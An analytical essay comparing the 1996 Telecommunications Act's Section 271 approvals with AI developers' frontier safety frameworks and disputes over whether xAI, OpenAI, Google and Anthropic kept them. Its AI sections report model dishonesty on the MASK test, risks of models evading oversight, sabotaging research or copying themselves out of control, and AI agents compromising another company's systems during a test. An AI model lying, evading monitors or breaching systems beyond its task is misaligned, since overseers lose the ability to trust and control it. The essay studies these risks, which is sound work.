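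AT&T's chairman asked Bell Atlantic to stop selling long distance until it had fixed its systems, and the company refused. A board member of an internet providers' association called the possible total of $27 million "a drop in the bucket". Tom Tauke, a senior vice president at Bell Atlantic, replied that local competition in New York was thriving and that rivals had won more than 1.5 million lines. New York's utility commission, acting alongside the FCC, made Bell Atlantic pay $10 million, more than the initial federal payment, to the carriers harmed by the ordering problems.

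The FCC released Bell Atlantic from the decree on 20 June, citing substantial improvements. The FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Announces that Bell Atlantic Has Satisfied Consent Decree* (2000) mentions no payment beyond the first $3 million. The FCC had relied on Bell Atlantic's own weekly reports, so the evidence of recovery is weaker than an outside audit would have provided. New York had adopted the same standards for its performance assurance plan, so they outlasted the decree.

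Bell Atlantic probably repaired the system mainly because it still needed approval in its other states, not because of the payments. It moved staff and money to New York from Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and postponed its Massachusetts application until the end of the summer. A spokeswoman told Channel Futures that the company wanted to deal with New York's software problems before going forward elsewhere. Because Congress had divided the reward by state, a company that had won one approval was still under pressure to comply, but only until its last application.

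By 2002 approvals were coming quickly, and the FCC created a team to review each company's compliance six and twelve months after approval. *BOC Busters* (Sunderland, 2002) reports that a lawyer for Covad welcomed the extra staff but doubted that announcing plans to enforce the rules would deter anyone.

### Did Section 271 increase local competition?

Economists tried to measure whether the reward had brought more rivals into local markets. In his comparison of GTE and the Bell companies, Mini also examined entry by December 1998, using 79 observations that each covered one incumbent in one state. After allowing for differences such as market size and customer density, he found that rivals were reselling more business lines in Bell territory than in other incumbents' territory, and had installed equipment in switching centres that served a larger share of the lines. He found no difference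 for resold residential lines. Because no Bell company had yet won approval, this is some of the most useful evidence on the incentive itself, although the incumbents had supplied the data voluntarily.

Shiman and Rosenworcel compared rivals' use of incumbents' lines in December 2000, without a statistical model. In the seven states that had approval by the time they wrote, rivals were leasing or reselling 13.1% of the Bell companies' lines, compared with 4.2% in the other Bell states and 2.0% for incumbents not subject to Section 271. They concluded that the incentive had worked, but acknowledged that smaller incumbents often served rural areas that attracted fewer rivals.

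Much of the gap between approved and unapproved states comes from New York and Texas. In the paper's data for June 2001, rivals had about 19% of the Bell companies' lines in those two states combined, about 8% in the other five approved states, and about 5% in Bell states without approval. Rivals had 17.4% in North Dakota, which had no approval. Causation could also run the other way, because a Bell company can more easily win approval where rivals already operate.

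*The effect of Section 271 on competitive entry into local telecommunications markets* (Brown and Zimmerman, 2004) tracked the number of local competitors with their own switches, the equipment that routes calls, in 49 states over six years. Its model allowed for permanent differences between states, national changes from year to year, and each state's own trend. The number of competitors rose in the year of approval and just before it. The results for the following year were ambiguous, and refusals had no statistically significant effect.

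This pattern would appear if companies opened their networks to win the reward, but also if they applied when they saw rivals coming. The finding about the following year is especially weak because the data ended in 2001 and only New York and Texas had won approval before then.

Flaherty and Zimmerman (2005), in *Does Allowing the Bells to Offer InterLATA Long-Distance Service Affect Entry*, used smaller areas and one more year of data. They counted competitors with their own switches in each of the local calling areas created by the break-up of AT&T, from 1996 to 2002, and looked separately at the two years before approval, the year of approval and the two years after. On average, states with approval had two more competitors in their local markets than they would have had without it. The extra year helped because 71% of eligible states had approval by the end of 2002, but many approvals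 were too recent to show much about what happened afterwards.

Both studies counted companies rather than customers, so a small firm with one switch had the same weight as AT&T. They also left out carriers that leased complete lines, an arrangement known as the network platform. Flaherty and Zimmerman excluded these carriers because the platform's legal future was uncertain, but rivals used it to serve most of their lines.

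Hausman, Leonard and Sidak (2002), in *Does Bell Company Entry into Long-Distance Telecommunications Benefit Consumers?*, studied the effect on customers using telephone bills from a random sample of households. They had consulted for the Bell companies for many years. They compared New York with Pennsylvania, and Texas with California. The Bell companies could not yet sell long distance in Pennsylvania or California.

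| State | Households using a competing carrier, first half of 1999 | Second half of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| New York (approved December 1999) | 3.5% | 17.2% |
| Pennsylvania | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| Texas (approved June 2000) | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| California | 8.2% | 9.1% |

The paper attributes the increase to the Bell companies' entry into long distance, because AT&T and MCI then had to offer their own packages of local and long-distance service. That is plausible, but the comparison starts well before either approval, so it includes the months in which Bell Atlantic and SBC were opening their networks to earn permission. The increase could therefore have come from the condition instead of from the Bell companies' entry.

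The studies are fairly good evidence that the prospect of the reward brought in more rivals. But none of them measured the quality of service that rivals received after approval, so they are poor evidence about backsliding.

### What did waiting cost callers?

Every year of delay also kept a competitor out of long distance. Hausman and colleagues estimated the loss by comparing 2,745 households' long-distance bills in the second half of 1999 with those in the second half of 2000. The average New York customer's bill fell from $20.03 a month to $18.09, a saving 8% larger than the same customer would have had in Pennsylvania. In Texas the extra saving was 11.5%. Applied to the whole country, the results implied that a household would save $25.20 a year on long distance, or roughly $2.5 billion across about 100 million households for each year of delay. Hausman and colleagues also estimated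 a saving of $19.20 per household on local service, but the fall in local bills was not statistically significant.

Their explanation was that a Bell company gains more from a price cut than a long-distance carrier does. Suppose a Bell company earns 2 cents a minute for connecting a call to its local network, whoever sells the call, and the seller earns another 4 cents a minute. If a lower price leads someone to talk for an extra minute, a long-distance carrier gains a little under 4 cents. A Bell company selling the same call gains nearly 6, so it has more reason to lower the price. It avoids what economists call double marginalisation, in which two separate companies each add a profit margin to the same product.

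The estimate depends on two pairs of states, so anything else that lowered prices in New York but not in Pennsylvania would look like an effect of Bell entry. Texas had also cut the charges that long-distance companies paid to use local networks. The study estimated that this cut accounted for about 12 percentage points of a 21 to 30% fall in prices per minute, and subtracted it. The sample included only customers of AT&T, MCI and Sprint, so it left out people who had moved all their calls to a Bell company.

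The savings in New York and Texas may have depended on the checklist, which the Bell companies there had met before entry. So even if the estimate is right, it does not establish that Congress should have let the Bell companies in at once. Shiman and Rosenworcel argued that an open local market protected long-distance competition. A Bell company that degraded AT&T's long-distance calls would lose business, because AT&T's customers could move their local service elsewhere, an option they would not have had in a closed market. Schwartz had accepted in 1997 that Bell entry could speed up price cuts, but he expected the effect to diminish over time, and a study of the first year cannot test that.

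The companies also had some control over the delay, since they could apply sooner if they opened their networks sooner. The $2.5 billion is therefore a reasonable guess at the cost of making customers wait after a market is already open, but a much less reliable guess at what customers would have gained from entry in 1996.

### The end of the platform and the sale of AT&T and MCI

Much of the new local competition relied on the network platform, which let a carrier serve households without building anything, by leasing at prices that regulators based on cost. In June 2001 it made up 65% of the lines that rivals obtained from Bell companies in approved states, compared with 22% elsewhere. In March 2004 a federal appeals court struck down several of the FCC's leasing rules, including those that supported the platform. AT&T stopped seeking new residential customers that summer. The FCC then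 ended the duty to lease switching at cost-based prices and gave carriers until March 2006 to make other arrangements.

Schwartz and the Justice Department had wanted local markets to be irreversibly open, but for carriers using the platform, the market stayed open only as long as the law kept the price down. No performance assurance plan could have protected them from higher prices, because a Bell company could meet every service standard and still charge more than a rival could afford.

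SBC bought AT&T in November 2005 and took its name, and Verizon bought MCI in January 2006. AT&T and MCI had accounted for most of the growth in local competition that Hausman and colleagues found in New York and Texas. They had also been two of the most important witnesses against the Bell companies. AT&T had kept its own records of late hot cuts in New York, and both had checked SBC's bills in Michigan. After the mergers, regulators could no longer expect either company to challenge its new owner's figures.

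Another of the original conditions, that a Bell company sell long distance through a separate affiliate, expired three years after approval in each state unless the FCC extended it. Congress had imposed it so that outsiders could see how the company treated its own business. The FCC's *Sunset of the BOC Separate Affiliate and Related Requirements* (2007) set up a new framework for the companies' long-distance service.

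*The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, 2026) collects views from people who worked on the Act or studied it, and they still disagree about its rules for sharing networks. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the Act passed, considers the connection and pricing rules necessary for competition. Jamison and Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, count them among the Act's least successful parts and blame them for years of litigation. The studies of entry give Hundt's view some support for the first few years, but the fate of the platform fits his critics' view better. John Mayo, an economist at Georgetown University, warns that the Act's effects are hard to separate from those of the internet and mobile phones, which spread at the same time.

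Jamison adds that the "grand bargain", in which local and long-distance companies would enter each other's markets, did not work out as planned. In his view, long distance was a separate market only because of old regulations, and the companies later became integrated wireless and broadband businesses. As mobile plans began to include nationwide calls, permission to sell long distance and the threat to withdraw it both lost most of their value.

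## How do AI safety frameworks tie new models to safeguards?

Under a safety framework, an AI developer repeats the same steps for each important new model, because any new model may be able to do something dangerous that its predecessor could not. A developer may release several models in a year, whereas a Bell company needed one approval for each state.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September (Anthropic, 2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies, and four more joined later. METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found twelve policies published by December 2025.

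Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic's current version is 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 after a rewrite earlier in the year. Google's is 3.1, from April 2026. OpenAI still relies on version 2, from April 2025. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

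### From a danger to a decision

Most frameworks follow the same five steps. Take the danger that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

1. The developer names the capability and works out how it could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
2. It sets a capability threshold, for example that the model can help a novice make a known biological weapon.
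3. It tests the model. OpenAI uses a version that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker may find a way round the refusals.
4. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer applies the matching safeguards.
5. Someone decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

Not every policy has all of these parts. *Common Elements* found that nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

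### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability. Each has a High level, at which a model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a Critical level, at which it creates a new kind of threat. The table gives shortened definitions. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| Capability | High | What High requires | Critical |
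|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before outside release | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the finding and use of important flaws | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
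| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Strong security | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Before OpenAI releases a High model, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, they must also do so during development. But OpenAI had not written the Critical standard when it published the framework. In all three categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, pointed out that the standard was missing.

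OpenAI first runs automated tests, for which it sets warning scores in advance. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. The group uses the scores and "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report lists the ways harm could happen, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision.

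OpenAI's framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". It gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but describes them as not "a definitive checklist". The FCC left "parity" just as open to interpretation, but it was a regulator judging a company's work, whereas OpenAI's leaders decide what "sufficiently" means for their own company.

### Google's critical and tracked levels

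Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm. Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. Two concern AI research. A model reaches the lower level when its use has substantially sped up AI progress, and the higher level when it can do, at about the same cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities.

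Version 3.1 of Google's framework added two tracked capability levels for significant but less than severe dangers. One covers smaller CBRN attacks, and the other covers a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

For each critical level, Google recommends how secure the model's weights should be, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. For the misuse levels, it recommends "2+", which is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. It recommends level 3 for the ability to speed up AI research and level 4 for the ability to automate it fully.

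Google also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. When a model triggers one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. If Google decides that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may respond by moving the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test has become too easy, but it also lets Google turn off a warning about its own model.

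A model that reaches a tracked or critical level needs a residual-risk assessment, which estimates the danger left after safeguards. The assessment can consider how well the safeguards work, how likely misuse is, how many people will have access to the model, and what rival models can already do. For a critical level, Google adds a safety case. Google may then release the model externally only after "the appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify, "determines the residual risk to be acceptable".

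In its last step, the risk-acceptance decision, Google can depart from the recommended security level. It must either reach that level or "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". It may make that assessment, for example, if its security matches that of similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Limiting access can also lower the assessed risk. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google was temporarily withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assessed the critical and tracked levels for CBRN weapons separately.

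### Acting on a danger that nobody has proved

The best-known use of a threshold came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards for any model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use CBRN weapons. The company had ruled this out for earlier models. It had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but the model could provide enough information about these weapons that Anthropic could no longer rule it out, so it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards.

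ASL-3 had two parts, one against theft of the weights and the other against misuse. The second aimed to make attackers "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic added automated filters for weapons-related requests and answers. The standard allowed for an occasional leak, so one successful attack would not by itself prove that the safeguards had failed.

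Developers are less likely to leave a dangerous model without safeguards if they act on doubt instead of waiting for proof. Suppose that the danger begins at 60 on some scale of ability, and that a test can be wrong by 10 points either way. A developer that waits for proof will add safeguards only when a model scores above 70. One that adds them unless it can rule the danger out will do so at any score above 50. A model whose true ability is 65 can score anywhere from 55 to 75, so it always gets safeguards under the second rule but may not under the first. If poor testing draws out so little of the model's ability that it scores 45, it gets no safeguards under either rule.

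OpenAI followed the same reasoning on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company tightened security and paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. The model got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of a well-protected operating system.

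The same post concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a test that used tricks to get around its training, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also added filters and monitoring, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

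These are real precautions, and they took OpenAI time. But the post does not include the refusal rate the company required, whereas the New York dispute over hot cuts had a stated target. Readers can tell that 91.5% is better than 59%, but not whether it is good enough.

OpenAI was also still writing its requirements while it developed the model that had to meet them. It had paused some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a cybersecurity test in an earlier incident compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It then continued smaller-scale work, and on 28 August, with new requirements in place, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. By the time it formally rated the model Critical, it could cite safeguards. OpenAI also decided when the model had "reached" that level, which partly determines whether "halt further development" should have meant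 a complete stop in the meantime.

### The same parts in different hands

The comparison below describes the frameworks as company policies. Some laws now add duties to them.

| Part | Section 271 | AI safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Congress wrote the checklist, and the FCC could not change it | The developer writes the thresholds and safeguards, and can change them |
| Trigger | A Bell company applied to sell long distance | The developer finds that a model has reached a threshold, or may have |
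| Evidence | The company's figures, outside tests and rivals' records | The developer's tests, and outside tests where it arranges them |
| Checker | The state commission and the Justice Department | A group inside the company |
| Decision-maker | The FCC | The company's leadership |
| Reward | Long-distance sales in one state | Release of the model |
| Power to take back | The FCC could suspend or revoke approval | The company can withdraw or restrict its own model |
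| Likely complainants | Carriers to which the company owed access | Mostly staff and outside researchers |

Google has used its power to change the list to add its tracked levels, but it has also made its conditions vaguer. Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 set a threshold for AI research at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 kept "substantially accelerating" but measured it against "historical rates", as does version 3.1. An outsider could have tried to check whether progress had doubled, but it is much harder to check whether it has accelerated "substantially". Google also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

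The change of trigger matters even more. A Bell company had to prove that its market was open, so weak evidence hurt its application and it was tempted to exaggerate how open the market was. An AI developer has to add safeguards only if it finds a danger, which tempts it to look less hard. Under Google's framework, Google will treat a model's risk as acceptable if an assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the levels, so a careless test can lead straight to release.

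Developers have reasons to test their models thoroughly, because they want to know what the models can do and customers pay for ability. OpenAI's framework treats any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model might do. The Opus 4 and Astra decisions show that developers sometimes act on bad news about their own products. But in both cases the developer looked and found something, and outsiders can't count the cases in which a developer should have tested more thoroughly.

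Competing carriers wanted the Bell company to do more, but people who complain about AI safeguards will probably want them to do less, because those who notice a safeguard every day are mostly users whose legitimate work it has blocked. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company accepted that the safeguards would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. Such complaints may well be justified, but they give a developer a steady reason to loosen its safeguards.

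### What if a competitor is less careful?

Several frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI may do so if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protection stronger than the competitor's.

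Google's version is looser. In its residual-risk assessment, Google may consider whether a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected, since its own release would then add less danger. Google may also accept weaker security than the framework recommends if other companies protect similar models no better. The framework does not require Google to announce when it uses either argument.

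In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. Meta's threshold also depends on what is available elsewhere, since it applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks Meta lists.

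The argument for these clauses is that if attackers can use another model, a strict safeguard drives customers away from the careful company and makes the public hardly any safer. Google says in its framework that some of its protections will work only if the whole industry adopts them. Stelling and colleagues also cite a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage.

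The argument against these clauses is that many small additions can add up to a large risk. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting dangerous help from any one model, and the chances are independent. A second model raises the attacker's chance of success to 36%, a third to 49%, a fourth to 59% and a fifth to 67%. The fifth developer can accurately call its contribution of 8 percentage points small, although the five models together have more than tripled the attacker's chance. If the same trick works on every model, the later ones add much less, and the case for the clause is stronger. A developer would have to find out which of these is true before using the clause, and only OpenAI's version comes close to requiring that.

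Relative standards can also fall, because if one company lowers its safeguards, the others can measure themselves against that lower level. OpenAI's rule that it must stay above its competitor limits this, but a careful company could still lower its safeguards almost to the level of a careless one. The telephone regulators' parity test had a similar weakness, though the regulators also had fixed benchmarks for some measures.

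OpenAI's clause is the easiest of these to defend, because outsiders would learn that the company had used it. A threshold that every developer had to meet would be better. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI has now called for shared limits that would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before building more capable AI. The proposal did not say where the first limit should be or how a company would pass it.

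### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, scored all twelve frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses them, responds to them and governs the process. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

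Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. According to the study, a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%. Companies could therefore improve at least their written frameworks a good deal by borrowing from one another.

The scores in particular areas are more useful than the totals. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model. None promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. All scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept. Without such details, an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has kept its word.

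The researchers scored only what each framework promised, so Anthropic's 34% does not measure how safe its models were or how much of the necessary work it carried out. A company could score well with a detailed document that it ignored, or badly with a short document despite good private practices. A threshold could also earn a good score even if the company had set it too high to catch anything. The scoring involved judgement, though the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

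Some of the scores are also out of date because the study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and version 3.0 of Google's, which the companies have since replaced. Google's tracked levels partly address the criticism that most of its dangers had only a single level. OpenAI's score is still relevant because the company has not yet replaced version 2.

A company could raise its score by writing firmer promises without changing how it tests or protects a model, which would be paper compliance with the scoring itself. Firmer promises would still be useful, because if a company commits to a number, someone can later check whether it met it.

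## Have AI developers kept to their own conditions?

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a numerical limit on how often its models could lie in a standard test. A week later it released a model that exceeded the limit. Outside groups have since accused OpenAI and Google of failing to follow their own safety frameworks, and Anthropic of dropping a promise that had become inconvenient. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out all four complaints on behalf of the Midas Project, which campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises. A campaign group looks for failures, so the companies' own documents are better evidence on any disputed point they cover.

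### xAI's limit of 50%

xAI (2025) dated its Risk Management Framework 20 August. One of the two dangers it covers is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an online critique, quotes the condition that xAI set for releasing a system: "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK tests whether a model will say what it believes. The tester first asks neutral questions to find out what the model believes, then pressures it to say something else, for example by asking it to write publicity for a company with something to hide. An answer that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, so a lower dishonesty rate is better. The model can also dodge the question, so the percentages of honest and dishonest answers need not add up to 100%.

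According to Gallagher, xAI's next model, Grok Code Fast 1, scored 71.9%. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported the breach from company documents after the watchdog AI Lab Watch had pointed it out. Gallagher writes that xAI defended itself by saying the limit did not apply to a model built for coding.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) weakens that defence. In it the company acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4. It rated the new model low risk partly because the model was less capable than Grok 4 at tasks that could help an attacker. That is a reasonable argument about misuse, but the limit was about honesty. The framework does leave xAI some room, because its introduction describes the thresholds as ones that xAI "may utilize". The condition itself,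 as quoted, has no exception for coding models, and this is the clearest breach of the four.

Gallagher adds that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had "an honesty rate of 49%", just below the threshold. xAI's limit was on lies, so Gallagher must have meant a dishonesty rate, which means the model passed by one percentage point.

Such a narrow pass is weak evidence that the model's real rate was below 50%. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a model would lie on 51% of all such questions. It will still score below 50% about one time in four, by luck alone. If a company tests three slightly different versions of that model and releases whichever one passes, there is about a 58% chance that at least one will pass. Nothing suggests that xAI did this, but its rule would not have prevented it. A score of 71.9% is too far from 50% to be explained by luck.

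A model can also pass in one mode and fail in another, so a limit that does not specify the mode lets the company choose the one that passes. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives that model's dishonesty rate as 47% when it reasons before answering, which is within the limit, and 63% when it does not, which is well outside it. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) rated the model low risk overall.

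Even a comfortable pass on MASK would not have shown that people could keep control of the model. According to the online critique, MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", meaning the danger that a powerful model pursues aims its developer did not intend. That seems a little too strong, because a model that lies under mild pressure is harder to supervise. But lying in a publicity exercise is very different from resisting shutdown, and a company could train a model to do well on MASK without making it more honest elsewhere. The breach shows that xAI did not keep its word, but it is much weaker evidence about how dangerous Grok Code Fast 1 was.

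xAI has since replaced the document. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, was its version for California's new AI law, and in the June 2026 edition xAI told readers to expect "significant changes" as its models improve.

### What did a High rating require of OpenAI?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It had passed the warning scores on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that these scores did not prove the model had reached the High level, but that OpenAI could not rule it out. OpenAI therefore treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time and added filters, account monitoring and identity checks to stop people from misusing it. The dispute is about safeguards against the model itself, which might sabotage research or copy itself out of OpenAI's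 control while staff were using it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" among its requirements for models rated High in cybersecurity. This requirement has no further condition, but the column beside it, which explains the danger, refers to models that could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a many-step task, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

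The Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring the requirement and so breaking California's law, which obliges developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, although it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". It had already said in the system card that it meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. Gallagher reports that two critics, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, found no ambiguity.

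The text supports the critics' reading. The rule is plain in the list of requirements, which is where anyone would look for OpenAI's obligations. OpenAI's reading is possible, because a safeguard ought to match the danger it guards against. It also has some support in the framework, which lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy. But OpenAI announced its interpretation in the same document as the release, when it already needed a particular answer.

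OpenAI did not claim to have met the stricter standard. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but it reviewed the activity only afterwards, so it could not have stopped a harmful action. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use. If the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI very probably broke its framework.

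Another problem with OpenAI's reading is that it depends on establishing whether a model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for this and relied on substitutes. It had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. It could not confidently rule out long-range autonomy either, but it took the lack of evidence as a reason to leave the safeguards off.

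Outside tests gave conflicting evidence. *Model Evaluation*, a report by the security firm Irregular, found that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of its long attack scenarios and lost track of what it was doing when early assumptions proved wrong. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested the model before release, saw it still making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. On balance, the model was probably not capable of a sustained campaign against OpenAI. This supports OpenAI's decision to use it, but does not justify how the company interpreted its own rule.

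OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in future versions of the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company has since called its original framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

### Which model had Google tested?

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which the model works on a problem for longer before answering. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

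The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out "additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro since the update, and that the public used the model for seven days before anyone outside Google had seen its evaluations.

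The inference is plausible, but the timing alone does not prove it, because Google could have improved Deep Think separately while finishing the next model. The jump from 31.1% to 84.6% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares a mode that runs for longer before answering with the ordinary model. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer.

Google's first answer did not address the condition, which, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on what an update can do, not on the underlying model. If a longer-thinking mode makes an old model much more capable, the old tests may underestimate the danger, and the framework calls for new ones. The second answer could be a complete defence, since a company can promise to evaluate a model without promising to publish the evaluation. But it gave outsiders no dates, test names or results.

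The record therefore doesn't show whether Google broke its framework. A dated report identifying the exact version tested would settle the question. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the things such frameworks cover. But when models change between official versions, a rule about timing is of little use unless the company also records exactly what it tested.

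### Anthropic drops the pause

Anthropic's case is different because nobody disputes what the company did. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set safety levels for increasingly dangerous models. According to a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic confirmed that it would "no longer abide by" the commitment, citing stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

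*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the main justification as a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on every leading developer. If Anthropic alone slowed down to finish its safeguards, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose much of its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, gave another reason. He wrote that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic's staff found that a model had crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company might have to stop while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

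His account deserves weight because he admits a weakness in his own company's process, although it also supports the change he wanted. The earlier calculation of when a firm gains by faking compliance makes his account more convincing. If real compliance costs 30, a firm that gets no second chance would comply as long as the checker caught more than 15% of fakes. If real compliance means a long pause that costs 90, and the other invented numbers stay the same, the checker must catch more than 75%. A more expensive condition therefore needs a better checker, and Anthropic was checking its own compliance.

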